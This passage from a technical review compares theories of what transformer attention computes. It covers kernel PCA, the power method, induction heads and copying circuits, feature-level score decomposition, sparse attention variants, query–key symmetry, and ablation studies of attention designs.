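The definition of K̃ supports the smaller numbers. Because g(k) includes the key's score with itself, each key's feature vector has a squared length of at most 1. The eigenvalues of K̃ add up to the total squared length of the centered features, so their sum cannot exceed the number of tokens. ViT-tiny normally splits an image into 196 patches and adds one token for classification, which limits any eigenvalue to 197. The reported maximum of 648.46 therefore cannot be an eigenvalue of K̃.

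Tiny eigenvalues also explain why the ratios looked constant. If all the ratios are close to zero, so are the differences between them, whether or not the vector is an eigenvector. To show this, Sarıtaş and Yıldız added random noise to true eigenvectors of K̃. The differences rose from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁷, which still looks like zero on a plot like the original. Dividing by the size of the ratios made the errors obvious.

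The reproduction also has limitations. Sarıtaş and Yıldız standardized the keys before computing the eigenvalues to keep the calculation stable. In one model this reduced the largest eigenvalue from about 0.0012 to 0.0002, a substantial change but far too small to explain a millionfold gap. Like Teo and Nguyen, they measured the projection error using squared lengths, because they could not tell which component belonged to which coordinate. They also did not test models with a causal mask, which pose an additional difficulty for the theory.

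Their results are consistent with the algebra, which shows that a head with the special values computes kernel PCA. They also do not rule out that attention is some other kind of projection. Sarıtaş and Yıldız contrast the theory with a related account by Chen and colleagues (2023), which is based on singular value decomposition, a relative of PCA that allows asymmetric kernels. Chen and colleagues add a term to the training loss to produce the alignment and do not claim that ordinary training produces it.

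The results also do not count against the attention mechanism that Teo and Nguyen designed with their theory. This mechanism is meant to separate the keys into a simple underlying pattern and a few large errors, using attention to estimate the pattern. In an image classifier with W_Q = W_K, six rounds of this procedure in the first layer raised ImageNet accuracy from 70.44% to 71.49%. With separate query and key matrices, four rounds raised it only from 72.11% to 72.34%. Sarıtaş and Yıldız attribute the gains to the added procedure, which can help whether or not ordinary attention performs kernel PCA. Teo and Nguyen do not appear to have published a reply.

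### Where attention does learn principal components

Attention can learn principal components when finding them lowers the training loss. *Attention-based PCA* (Maulen-Soto and Boyer, 2026) proves this for a single softmax head that reconstructs each token from a weighted average of all tokens in the prompt. The tokens come from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance Σ. The value matrix is the identity, and the score between tokens x and y is λ(μ·x)(μ·y), where λ is a fixed positive number and the vector μ is the only learned parameter.

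With unlimited tokens, the softmax average has a simple form. Weighting a Gaussian distribution by e^(c·y) moves its mean from zero to Σc and leaves its shape unchanged. In this head, c = λ(μ·x)μ, so the output for token x is

λ(μ·x)Σμ

From almost every starting point, μ converges during training to ±u/√(λσ), where u is the top principal component and σ is the variance along it. The output for a token x is then (u·x)u, the projection of x onto u. For example, if the two coordinates of the tokens are independent with variances 4 and 1, and λ = 1, μ converges to ±(0.5, 0) and the head maps (3, 1) to (3, 0).

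Restricting the head to a single vector μ produces PCA. If the head could learn any query–key matrix, it could use the inverse of Σ and reconstruct every token perfectly, without singling out any component.

Maulen-Soto and Boyer also proved that training on long enough finite prompts leads to nearly the same μ, and simulations with 100 tokens agreed. Their bound on the difference between the outputs for finite and infinite prompts starts to shrink only beyond about 10⁶² tokens, though they observed much faster convergence.

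This head stores the component in its weights, whereas kernel PCA would find new components for each context. When Maulen-Soto and Boyer also let the covariance vary from prompt to prompt around one shared direction, the head learned that direction, which need not be the top component of any particular prompt.

Other models do compute components from the context. *Learning Spectral Methods by Transformers* (2025) trains transformers on datasets paired with their correct principal components and reports that they can then perform PCA with high accuracy.

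Wu, Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Looped Transformers with Layer Normalization Provably Learn the Power Method*, identified the procedure that one such model learns. Their model applies the same linear attention layer repeatedly to a set of data vectors x_j and a random starting vector a. Training rewards it only for ending near the top principal component, here computed without subtracting the mean. They proved that each layer's update approaches

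a → Σ_j (x_j·a)x_j, rescaled to length 1

Each step of the power method, a standard algorithm for finding the top principal component, takes the dot product of a vector a with every data vector, then sums the data vectors weighted by those dot products. In attention terms, the dot products are the scores, and the data vectors serve as both keys and values. The step multiplies a by the matrix XXᵀ, where the columns of X are the data vectors, so it stretches a most along the direction with the largest eigenvalue. If the eigenvalues are 4 and 1 along the two axes, and a is rescaled to unit length after each step, then a moves from (0.6, 0.8) to about (0.95, 0.32) and then to (0.997, 0.083).

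The proof assumes that the data have no preferred direction across prompts and that training starts from particular weights. It also depends on normalization. The residual connection adds the old vector to each update, but the scale of the attention weights grows without limit during training, so the old vector matters less and less. Normalization keeps the result at length 1. Wu and colleagues proved that without normalization, a single layer cannot learn the exact power step, even when it is trained on the correct result of that step.

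## Attention heads as operations that copy information between positions

Researchers who study the internals of trained transformers usually describe an attention head as an operation that copies information from some positions in a text to another. Elhage and colleagues derived this account in 2021 by multiplying out the head's matrices. Unlike the kernel PCA account, it places no condition on the values. A head can copy anything its matrices allow, and researchers have to study the head to find out what that is.

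### Where to read and what to write

The score between tokens i and j, and the head's contribution to the residual stream of token i, are

score_ij = x_iᵀ(W_QᵀW_K)x_j/√d

contribution_i = Σ_j a_ij(W_OW_V)x_j

The query–key product, W_QᵀW_K, determines which positions the head reads. The output–value product, W_OW_V, determines what each of those positions adds to the residual stream. Only these products affect the output, so infinitely many changes to the individual matrices leave it unchanged, such as doubling the query and halving the keys in the three-token example.

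In general, take any invertible matrix M. Replace W_K with MW_K, and W_Q with (M⁻¹)ᵀW_Q. The new query–key product is W_QᵀM⁻¹MW_K, in which M⁻¹M cancels and leaves the old one. For example, let M have the rows (2, 0) and (1, 1):

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Query | (1, 2) | (−0.5, 2) |
| Key of token 1 | (3, 1) | (6, 4) |
| Key of token 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Dot product with token 1 | 5 | 5 |
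| Dot product with token 2 | 2 | 2 |

The query's first entry has changed sign and the angle between the two keys has shrunk from 72° to 56°, but the attention weights are the same. So the angles between keys, which Agarwal and colleagues measured in their small Bayesian models, can change without changing what a model does. The same is true of values, because W_O can undo any invertible change to W_V. Some designs limit the changes that can be made to queries and keys by normalizing them or rotating them according to position.

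In a model with one attention layer and no feed-forward layers, Elhage and colleagues could expand the two products into tables over the whole vocabulary. One table gives the score for every pair of tokens, and the other gives the effect of each attended token on every possible next token. Most heads in this model copied, meaning that they made a token more likely to appear again.

The split also predicts a specific kind of mistake. Suppose a head attends from "in" and "at" back to "keep" to predict "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". "Keep" contributes the same information whichever word attends to it, so the head must also raise the probability of "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in the weights.

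### An induction head, step by step

In a two-layer model, a head in the second layer can use the output of a head in the first. The best-known example is the induction head, which continues a repeated sequence by predicting B after "A B … A". Suppose the model has to predict the next token in a text that consists of a start marker followed by A B C A.

In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it and copies the earlier token's identity into the residual stream at the current position. When token B follows token A, the stream at B then encodes both that the current token is B and that the previous one was A.

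In the second layer, the induction head's query at the last position comes from the current token, A. Its keys come from the information about previous tokens. Suppose a match gives a score of 5 and everything else gives 0:

| Token | Previous token, copied in layer 1 | Score with the final A in layer 2 | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Start | 0 | 0.007 |
| A | Start | 0 | 0.007 |
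| B | A | 5 | 0.974 |
| C | B | 0 | 0.007 |
| A | C | 0 | 0.007 |

The head attends almost entirely to B, and its output–value product copies B's identity to the last position, which raises the model's predicted probability that B comes next.

A single standard layer can't do this because its score depends only on the two tokens it compares and their positions, not on the token before B. Elhage and colleagues call the link between the two heads K-composition, since the first head's output shapes the second head's keys. Someone who looked only at the second head's attention weights would see that it attends to B, but not why.

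Elhage and colleagues tested this explanation on a sequence of random tokens repeated several times, where ordinary word statistics can't help, and the heads still attended to the right positions. They later corrected an error in the code behind one diagram. The corrected diagram confirmed the link to the previous-token head but showed that two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

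### Removing induction heads

Ablation means removing a head and measuring how much worse the model performs. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, ran more than 50,000 ablations on 34 transformers. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this advantage jumped early in training, from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of prediction loss), at the same time as induction heads formed.

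Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of the advantage they gained from using earlier context to predict later tokens. One-layer models normally never develop this advantage, but they did when each head could mix a token's key with the previous token's key. This mixing provides in one layer the information that an induction head otherwise needs two layers to obtain.

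Olsson and colleagues had correlations and examples for their largest models, but no ablations. In a 13-billion-parameter model, one head that copied random sequences also matched words across English, French and German. It attended to the word in an earlier sentence whose translation would come next. This suggests that the same mechanism can match meanings as well as identical tokens.

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) found that the importance of induction heads depends on what one measures. In 12 models with up to seven billion parameters, they compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task that a prompt demonstrates. Inserting a function-vector head's typical output can restore correct answers even when the prompt's examples have shuffled labels.

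Induction heads and function-vector heads are rarely the same heads, but heads that score high on one measure tend to score fairly high on the other. Yin and Steinhardt therefore removed induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, this reduced accuracy on tasks with ten examples about as little as removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads reduced accuracy much more.

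The order reversed on Olsson and colleagues' measure, which is how much better a model predicts later tokens than earlier ones. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this advantage more, though the difference narrowed as models got larger. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same division in three other models, and found that removing induction heads did more damage at later positions in the text.

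Some function-vector heads behaved like induction heads earlier in training, while no head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that copying helps a model learn the more abstract mechanism.

Induction heads remain essential for some tasks. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing all of them lowered the performance of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on artificial token sequences, while removing the same number of other heads had little effect. A model with 3 billion parameters got much worse but still did better than chance.

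### An account without an objective

Several of the other accounts describe attention as minimizing something, such as an energy, a prediction error or a coding rate, but the copying account has no such objective. It splits each head into two products, and because this algebra holds even for random weights, the split by itself is only a formula match. Anything more has to come from studying individual heads, and a Llama 2 model with seven billion parameters has 1,024 of them. The account predicts little about a head that nobody has examined, and it doesn't explain why training produced that head.

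Describing attention heads as copying operations produces claims about trained models that experiments can refute. For example, *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026) studied 11 models with up to about 70 billion parameters. The prompts stated relationships such as "Alice has daughter Beth" and "Beth has daughter Carol", and the models had to infer others. A small share of the keys and values linked names to their roles. When the researchers altered these keys and values, the models' answers changed in predictable ways, as if the prompts had stated different relationships.

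### Heads with several roles and roles with several heads

Applying this account head by head works best if each head has one role, but many have more than one. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined an early-layer head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that earlier research had described as measuring the width of a line of text. On a broad sample of text, the head also connected the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776", and the parts of long words. Its queries, keys and outputs formed a separate cluster for each behavior.

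A head can keep such roles apart because its output has many dimensions, and later layers can read each role from a different direction. A neuron in a feed-forward layer writes along only one direction, so later layers need other neurons to tell its roles apart. Luger and colleagues suggest splitting such a head into several simpler ones that together reproduce its output, but they have not yet done so.

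Another head, which seemed to select answers to multiple-choice questions, attended more generally to whatever content the model had marked as relevant, including in dialogues and sentiment tasks. Luger and colleagues think this is a single behavior but could not describe it precisely enough to test.

Conversely, one role may be spread over several heads. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a replacement for attention made of much smaller units and found that about 25% of the units corresponded to more than one original head. They also cite an attempt to interpret every head in a small GPT-2 model, which failed for more than 90% of them.

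A year later, Luger and colleagues knew of no confirmed case in a real language model. They set a stricter standard, requiring the behavior to be hard to understand from any one head and to become clear only when several are considered together. One of He and colleagues' units, which predicts "you" in repeated phrases, is divided almost equally between two heads. It doesn't meet the stricter standard because each of those heads is recognizably an induction head.

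Ablation is also harder to interpret when two heads do the same job, because removing either one may change nothing, which makes both look unimportant. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) discusses this problem and a related one, that setting a head's output to zero can give later layers vectors they never normally receive. Replacing the output with its average, as Yin and Steinhardt did, reduces the second problem but not the first.

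### Explaining the scores

Saying that a head attends to a token doesn't explain why it does. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, approach this through features, directions in the residual stream that tend to correspond to something recognizable, such as "the name of an aunt or uncle". A separately trained network called a sparse autoencoder approximates each token's vector as a sum of a few features. If u_m and u_n are feature directions, with strengths f_m at the query's position and g_n at the key's, the score becomes

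score = (1/√d) Σ_m Σ_n f_m g_n u_mᵀ(W_QᵀW_K)u_n + bias and error terms

Each term measures how much one pair of features raises or lowers the score. The formula uses only the query–key product, so the arbitrary choice of queries and keys does not affect it.

Kamath and colleagues applied this to a prompt that mentions "Aunt Sally" and ends with "Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku has to complete. An early group of heads copied information about "Aunt" to the token "Sally", as in the two-layer example. Later heads attended from the second "Aunt" to "Sally", partly because "Sally" carried the feature for names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed this feature from the keys of those later heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead.

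They had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads to get this effect. When they froze the attention of the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many, which suggests that some heads normally compensate when others stop attending.

The method also revealed an unexpected mechanism. When the model was asked whether a banana is yellow, some heads attended from the color to "banana" if the two matched, and others did so if they did not match. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from yes to no. The model did not seem to retrieve the banana's color first and then compare it with the color in the question.

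If 50 features are active at each position, a single score has 2,500 terms, one for each pair of features, and *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) notes that the result may depend on a balance among many of them. But a few often dominate. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) shows an example in which one pair is much stronger than all the others. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) found that in Pythia, a family of open language models, attention generally became easier to break into a few components during training. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) instead looked for low-dimensional parts of the query–key space, and found some that correspond to categories of meaning.

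A complete list of pairs explains only a score, but the attention weight also depends on the scores of all the other tokens. Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find which of those tokens matter. The error terms, which contain whatever the features miss, can also hide a step in the computation. In a multiple-choice question, the researchers traced the answer to a "correct answer" feature but could not fully trace where that feature came from.

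Explanations of single examples may also fail to generalize. For the head that links the tokens of a year, the feature pairs suggested that it works for every year from 1000 to 1999. Luger and colleagues tested every year in that range and found that the head attended strongly only up to 1986.

They had more success predicting a head that attends between things that don't belong together. They wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, though one was in another country. In 98% of them, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own. After subtracting averages, the cosine similarity between a country's query and the keys of its own cities was −0.47, compared with 0.01 for other cities. A change of basis could alter the size of these numbers, though not the sign of any individual dot product. On ordinary text the pattern was much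 less clean, and many of the head's examples didn't clearly fit it.

### Sparser units and sparser attention

Another response is to replace the heads with units that are easier to describe. Lorsa, a replacement developed by He and colleagues, was trained to reproduce the output of each attention layer in two language models. Each unit writes along only one direction. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 units replace 12 heads, and 64 of them are active for any token.

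Some of the units have very specific roles. When Llama-3.1-8B is given the prompt "36+62=", three units carry information about the first number to the final position. One is active for numbers from 27 to 43, another for last digits from 4 to 6, and the third for last digits from 6 to 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions.

In 24 comparisons of how well automatic descriptions fit, Lorsa units did better than sparse autoencoder features in six, worse in three and about equally well in 15. These scores measure how easy the units are to describe, not how much of the model's behavior they explain. Lorsa's attention scores also remain hard to interpret. Shortening the queries and keys hurt performance, so He and colleagues kept them at full length and shared them among groups of units. Luger and colleagues add that units with a single output direction split up broader behaviors. For instance,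 Lorsa has separate induction units for last names, abbreviations and Italian text, where a single copying operation might be a better description.

In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) added a gate to every attention link between two tokens. Each gate is either open or closed, and its probability of opening depends on the query and key. Further training closed as many gates as possible while keeping the prediction loss near its original level. A closed gate passes on nothing, so a head no longer has to read from at least one position, as it would with softmax alone.

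| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | Original | Sparse |
|---|---|---|
| Attention links in use | 100% | 0.22% |
| Prediction loss | 3.48 | about 3.50 |
| Heads that explain 90% of a copying prompt | 61 | 9 |
| Heads that carry 80% of the effect of "large" on "small" | more than 40 | 5 |

The last row refers to the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is". In OLMo-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, 0.44% of the links remained, and the loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. Across several tasks, explaining 90% of the behavior took 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections than in the original models.

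These percentages measure narrow behaviors. In the copying test, "90% of the behavior" means 90% of the model's preference for the correct token over a wrong one on a chosen prompt, so the result doesn't show that nine heads explain 90% of what GPT-2 does.

A related method sets most of a model's weights, rather than its attention links, to zero. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, this method also produces much smaller circuits, but training is unstable and hard to scale. Both methods produce a model that is easier to explain than an ordinary one. Draye and colleagues retrained all of GPT-2's weights, so the nine heads may be a simpler way to copy that the model learned during retraining, and the original model may copy differently.

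## Which accounts can hold together and where they contradict each other

The copying account doesn't restrict what a head copies, so it can be true of the same head as several other accounts. Some of the other accounts set conditions on the weights that cannot all hold at once. The table compares all eight accounts, writing the query–key product as W_QᵀW_K.

| Account | What the values are | Query–key product | What depth does | Strongest claim the evidence supports |
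|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel regression | Labels to average | Any; symmetric and positive semi-definite in the strict version | Repeats the averaging on new tokens | Formula match for every head; trained-model claim for one-layer denoisers |
| Memory and energy | The keys, or a fixed matrix times the keys | A positive multiple of the identity, if the tokens are the memories | Continues the search | Trained-model claim for one-layer denoisers |
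| Learning step | Labels of the examples, or errors in predicting them | Compares the examples' inputs | Adds a step of fitting | Trained-model claim for small models on regression tasks |
| Bayesian inference | Hypotheses, such as possible clean tokens | Set by the noise; any in the loose version | Refines the prior | Trained-model claim for one-layer denoisers |
| Particles | Forces between tokens | A multiple of the identity in the main theorem | Lets clusters form and merge | Theorems about simplified models; clustering in some trained ones |
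| Compression | The same vectors as the queries and keys | Symmetric and positive semi-definite | Compresses the tokens further | Trained-model claim for CRATE as a whole, but not for its attention step |
| Kernel PCA | Numbers fixed by all the keys in the context | Any | Nothing specific | Formula match, given special values |
| Copying | Whatever the head passes on | Any | Lets later heads use what earlier heads copied | Trained-model claim for heads that researchers have tested |

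The one-layer denoisers appear in three rows because their update fits all three accounts.

### One update with several names

To see how the accounts coincide, take a Gaussian kernel, set W_Q and W_K to √β times the identity, and set W_V to the identity. A token q then moves to

q → Σ_j a_j z_j, with a_j proportional to exp(−β‖q − z_j‖²/2)

This is the update in the denoising model of Smart and colleagues. If β = 1, the other tokens are 1 and −1, and q is 0.5, the result is 0.462, which has at least four correct descriptions:

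| Account | What 0.462 is |
|---|---|
| Kernel regression | The estimate at 0.5 from the points 1 and −1, with each point's position as its label |
| Bayesian inference | The posterior mean of a hidden number, either 1 or −1, after a noisy reading of 0.5 |
| Memory and energy | The state after one step down the energy −ln Σ_j exp(−(q − z_j)²/2), which falls from −0.188 to −0.190 |
| Particles | The point toward which the two tokens pull a third token at 0.5 |

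Smart and colleagues show that this agreement depends on the Gaussian kernel. When only one token is stored, for example, the average is that token whatever the kernel, so the update always goes straight to it. For the update also to be a gradient step with a fixed step size, the slope of the energy must grow in proportion to the distance from the token, which makes the energy a parabola and the kernel a Gaussian. Ordinary dot-product attention meets this condition only if all the keys have the same length.

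In linear attention, the memory, regression and learning accounts coincide. A linear memory stores a value v under a key k by adding the matrix vkᵀ to a running sum. Wang and colleagues derive linear attention from a single gradient step, which produces the same sum. *Depth Memory* (2026) describes these links and traces the learning rule of DeltaNet-style models to 1960.

### Freeing the matrices

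The matrices in an ordinary transformer don't have to be this simple. The energy account is the first to fail when the value matrix can vary. If W_V doubles every token in the example, the output becomes 0.924 and the energy rises to −0.143, although the account requires it to fall. CRATE's derivation and the prediction that all tokens meet also fail, since both depend on a particular value matrix.

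The kernel regression account still holds, because its labels can be anything. So does a weaker Bayesian reading, in which the output is the posterior mean of the value instead of the token. Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, sets out the assumptions behind this reading and points out that a posterior mean may not be enough to predict the next token. Suppose three hypotheses have the values 1, 0 and −1. Certainty about the middle one gives a mean of 0, and so does an even split between the other two, although the two cases may require different predictions. If each hypothesis had a value along its own axis, the average would preserve all three probabilities. This is one reason a model might benefit from values that differ from its keys.

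If the query–key product is also unconstrained, the denoising account no longer holds, because a head can then favor tokens unlike the query. The strict version of kernel regression also fails. The particle account is less sensitive to this change, because one of its convergence theorems allows any query and key matrices if the value matrix is the identity.

When the weight matrices are unconstrained, the loose versions of the kernel regression and Bayesian inference accounts still hold, as does the copying account's split of the matrices into two products. But all three match attention only in its formula.

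### Why a formula match is cheap

Any set of positive weights that sum to one can be written as a softmax, with the logarithms of the weights as scores. A portfolio of 50% stocks, 30% bonds and 20% cash has the weights softmax(ln 0.5, ln 0.3, ln 0.2), and its return is the weighted average of three returns. The portfolio therefore matches the attention formula without retrieving memories, so matching the formula does not by itself show that a system retrieves memories.

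One gradient descent step of size 1 on the error ½ Σ_j p_j‖v_j − m‖², starting from m = 0, gives the same average, Σ_j p_j v_j. Any procedure that averages with positive weights therefore matches attention and can also be described as a step of learning.

Much of the overlap between accounts comes from one function, ln Σ_j exp(s_j), where the s_j are the scores. Its slope with respect to each score is that token's attention weight. In the three-token example, the function equals ln 7 and its slope for the first token is 4/7. The function appears with a minus sign in the Hopfield energy. It is also the maximum of Litman's transport objective and, in the Bayesian account, the logarithm of the total that normalizes weights into probabilities. Derivations that start from any of these accounts therefore arrive at softmax. *On attention heads and bilinear forms* (O'Desky, 2026) uses the slope property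 to define a general class of attention functions, in which other convex functions can replace this one.

The kernel regression account can fit several competing attention designs equally well, including some that change or replace softmax. Santos and colleagues show that keeping only the k highest scores before the softmax corresponds to Gaussian regression on the k nearest neighbors. Another variant, which sets negative scores to zero and divides the rest by their sum, corresponds to regression with a different kernel.

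Such matches can still be useful. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (Serret, Cortinovis and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways to compute attention faster using the kernel form. These methods work whether or not the values are labels in any meaningful sense.

Matching a head's attention weights is informative when an account has to do it on many texts with the same W_Q and W_K. If the query and key vectors have enough dimensions, one can choose them to produce any table of positive attention weights for a single text. A trained head must use the same matrices on every text, so an account that specifies them makes predictions about untested texts.

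### When different descriptions conflict

Two accounts can both be true if they describe different things. Given "A B … A", an induction head raises the probability that B comes next. A Bayesian predictor whose prior favors repetition would do the same, so the Bayesian account can describe the behavior while the copying account describes the mechanism. But the behavior does not determine the mechanism, since networks without attention did about as well as the transformer on Agarwal and colleagues' mapping task.

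Accounts conflict when they predict different outputs. Take the earlier regression prompt, with the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), and ask for the output at 3:

| Procedure | Prediction |
|---|---|
| One gradient step from zero, of size 0.2 | 3 |
| Kernel regression, Gaussian kernel with bandwidth 1 | 3.64 |
| Retrieval of the label stored with the nearest input | 4 |
| Bayesian linear regression, with prior and noise variances of 1 | 5 |
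| Three gradient steps of size 0.2 | 5.25 |
| Exact least squares | 6 |

Averaging or retrieving the two labels cannot give more than 4, so if a model answers 5, some other part of it must do more. But that answer would not distinguish Bayesian regression from gradient descent, because a single gradient step of size 1/3 also gives 5. To tell them apart, researchers would have to choose the step size on some prompts and test it on others.

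### Values tied to the keys or learned separately

The sharpest disagreement about weights is over the values. The memory, compression and kernel PCA accounts all tie the values to the keys, but a standard transformer learns W_V separately, and Sarıtaş and Yıldız found that trained values did not match those of kernel PCA.

*Tensor Decomposition of Transformer Key-Value Caches* (2026) provides further evidence by comparing the keys and values that language models store while processing text. Approximating the values to a given accuracy took about twice as many directions as approximating the keys. Under the same compression, the error was typically about 2.4 times as large for the values as for the keys.

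These results rule out values that equal the keys or a rotated copy of them. They do not fully rule out values that equal a fixed matrix times the keys, because that matrix could amplify directions in which the keys vary little.

*Q-First* (2026) suggests that the difference develops during training. In a released model, the stable rank of W_V, a measure of how many directions the matrix uses strongly, was about three times that of W_Q and W_K. In a model with the same architecture trained on 3% of the compute-optimal amount of data, the three matrices had similar stable ranks. Reducing W_Q and W_K to 48 directions in the released model raised its prediction loss by 1.92 bits per byte of text, while doing the same to W_V raised it by 4.62.

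What a head attends to also seems largely unrelated to whether it copies. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (Li, 2026) found no significant correlation, across GPT-2's 144 heads, between several measures of a head's query–key product and how strongly its output–value product copies tokens. The copying account allows for this because it treats the two products separately.

The one-layer denoisers learned to tie values to keys, but predicting the next word rarely requires returning a clean copy of an input token.

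### Clusters or distinct tokens

The particle and compression accounts contradict each other on whether tokens should end up at one point or stay spread out as a whole. They can agree at intermediate depths, because several tight, well-separated clusters can be both a long-lived particle state and a good solution to the compression objective.

The distance between clusters can help distinguish the particle account from the compression account. Clusters that keep merging with depth would favor the particle account, while clusters that stay apart would favor compression. Similarity within clusters can't distinguish the two, because it should rise under both. Existing measurements of trained models mostly average over all pairs of tokens, which mixes similarity within clusters with distance between them.

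### How symmetric trained query–key matrices are

Several accounts, at least in their strict versions, require the query–key product to be symmetric, so measuring its symmetry in trained models is a useful test of them. Like any square matrix, the product is the sum of a symmetric part, which contributes the same score in both directions, and an antisymmetric part, whose contribution changes sign when the direction is reversed. If the score from "marsupial" to "mammal" is 3 and the score from "mammal" to "marsupial" is 1, the symmetric part contributes 2 to both scores, and the antisymmetric part contributes 1 to the first and −1 to the second.

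*The underlying structures of self-attention* (Saponati, Sager and colleagues, 2025) derives how training should affect this balance. When token j helps to predict token i, training adds a multiple of x_i x_jᵀ to the product. Encoders such as BERT learn to fill in missing words from both sides, so each pair of tokens also contributes roughly the transpose, x_j x_iᵀ. Decoders such as GPT predict each token only from earlier ones, so they lack this second term.

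Pretrained models fit this prediction. The products were more symmetric in encoders than in decoders across many model families, including models for images and audio. Saponati and colleagues also trained encoders that started with symmetric products. In five of six comparisons, these encoders ended with a lower loss than the ordinary model and needed 20% to 73% fewer passes through the data to match its final loss. Their products became less symmetric during training, so training did not favor perfect symmetry even in encoders.

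Decoders are less symmetric than encoders but still more symmetric than chance. O'Desky examined 9,512 heads in 14 decoder models. Depending on the model, 76% to 99% of the heads were more symmetric than the average for random matrices, whose symmetric and antisymmetric parts are about equally large.

To measure similarity in the strict kernel sense, a symmetric matrix must also have no negative eigenvalues. O'Desky proved that for almost all query and key matrices of the usual shapes, exactly half of the nonzero eigenvalues of the symmetric part are negative, and this was true of every head examined. Random matrices have the same property, so training did not create it, but training does affect the sizes of the eigenvalues. The positive ones dominated in 57% of heads, which therefore lean toward matching similar vectors, while 14% lean toward matching dissimilar vectors because the negative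 ones dominated. The rest were close to balanced.

Jamil and Kapadia (2026), in *The Routing and Filtering Structure of Attention*, measured heads' scores on real text instead of their weights. The symmetric part was usually larger here too, and in GPT-2 Large the antisymmetric part was larger in only 48 of 720 heads. But BERT, the only encoder among their five models, was no more symmetric than the GPT-2 models, which seems to contradict Saponati and colleagues.

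Measuring the weights treats all directions equally, while measuring the scores depends on the directions that real token vectors occupy. Scores can also look symmetric for reasons that have no effect on attention. Suppose the scores between two tokens are 1 and −1, and each token's score with itself is 0. This table of scores is perfectly antisymmetric. Adding 10 to every score makes it almost perfectly symmetric but doesn't change the attention. In a decoder, the causal mask also discards one of the two scores for every pair of different tokens. Saponati and colleagues' theory is about weights, so measuring the weights is the better test of it.

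Li tested what each part does more directly by replacing the query–key product of one GPT-2 head at a time with only its symmetric or only its antisymmetric part. The increases in prediction loss, summed over all heads, were 2.60 when the symmetric part was removed and 0.39 when the antisymmetric part was removed. On repeated random sequences, however, removing the antisymmetric part of a single induction head raised the loss from 0.21 to 1.77. None of Li's measures of the matrices predicted which heads would depend on that part.

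Models can also learn to rely less on either the symmetric or the antisymmetric part. Jamil and Kapadia trained a language model in which scores between different tokens were purely antisymmetric. Its perplexity was 31.14, compared with 27.87 for a standard model of about the same size, so symmetric scores helped but were not essential. Li trained two-layer models with a penalty that pushed the query–key product toward symmetry. With learned position vectors, the penalized models took 2.9 times as long to develop induction but eventually performed it just as well.

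Weight symmetry is harder to interpret in models that rotate queries and keys according to position, such as Llama and many other recent models. The rotation makes the score depend on the order of the two tokens, so a head can distinguish earlier tokens from later ones even if W_QᵀW_K is perfectly symmetric.

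## How transformers are designed without an agreed theory

Engineers build transformers that work without agreeing on what attention computes. A principled theory of design would explain each part of the architecture and predict the effect of changing it. Vaswani and colleagues come close to this for the division of the scores by √d. They explain why it is needed and predict that models with long query and key vectors will train poorly without it. Few other parts have an argument like this, so designers usually change a part, train a model and compare the results. Gan and colleagues call for a move from such "engineering heuristics" to a principled science.

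### Replacing parts of attention

In *Deconstructing Attention*, Xue, Moosavi and Aletras (2025) made such comparisons systematically. They trained models with about 500 million parameters on up to 15 billion tokens, replacing standard attention with one of six variants while keeping the number of parameters the same. In some models every layer used the variant, and in others the layers alternated between the variant and standard attention.

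| Variant | What it changes | Accuracy, every layer | Perplexity, every layer | Accuracy, alternating | Perplexity, alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing | 51.9% | 38.1 | – | – |
| MLP | A small network processes each token separately | 40.0% | 993.5 | 48.7% | 45.8 |
| Approximate | A polynomial replaces the exponential | 50.2% | 47.9 | 51.6% | 39.4 |
| Non-approximate | A token's score depends only on that token | 39.3% | over 9,000 | 52.9% | 39.4 |
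| Random-fixed | Queries and keys come from the same random vectors for every text | 48.0% | 84.8 | 49.8% | 39.3 |
| Text-fixed | Queries and keys always come from one unrelated text | 50.0% | 79.1 | 52.6% | 38.5 |
| Static | Queries and keys come from the tokens' initial vectors | 49.4% | 79.9 | 51.8% | 38.7 |

Accuracy is averaged over seven language-understanding tasks, on which guessing scores 39.9%. Two variants score about the same as guessing when every layer uses them. The MLP variant cannot pass information between tokens, so its failure shows only that some mixing between tokens is necessary.

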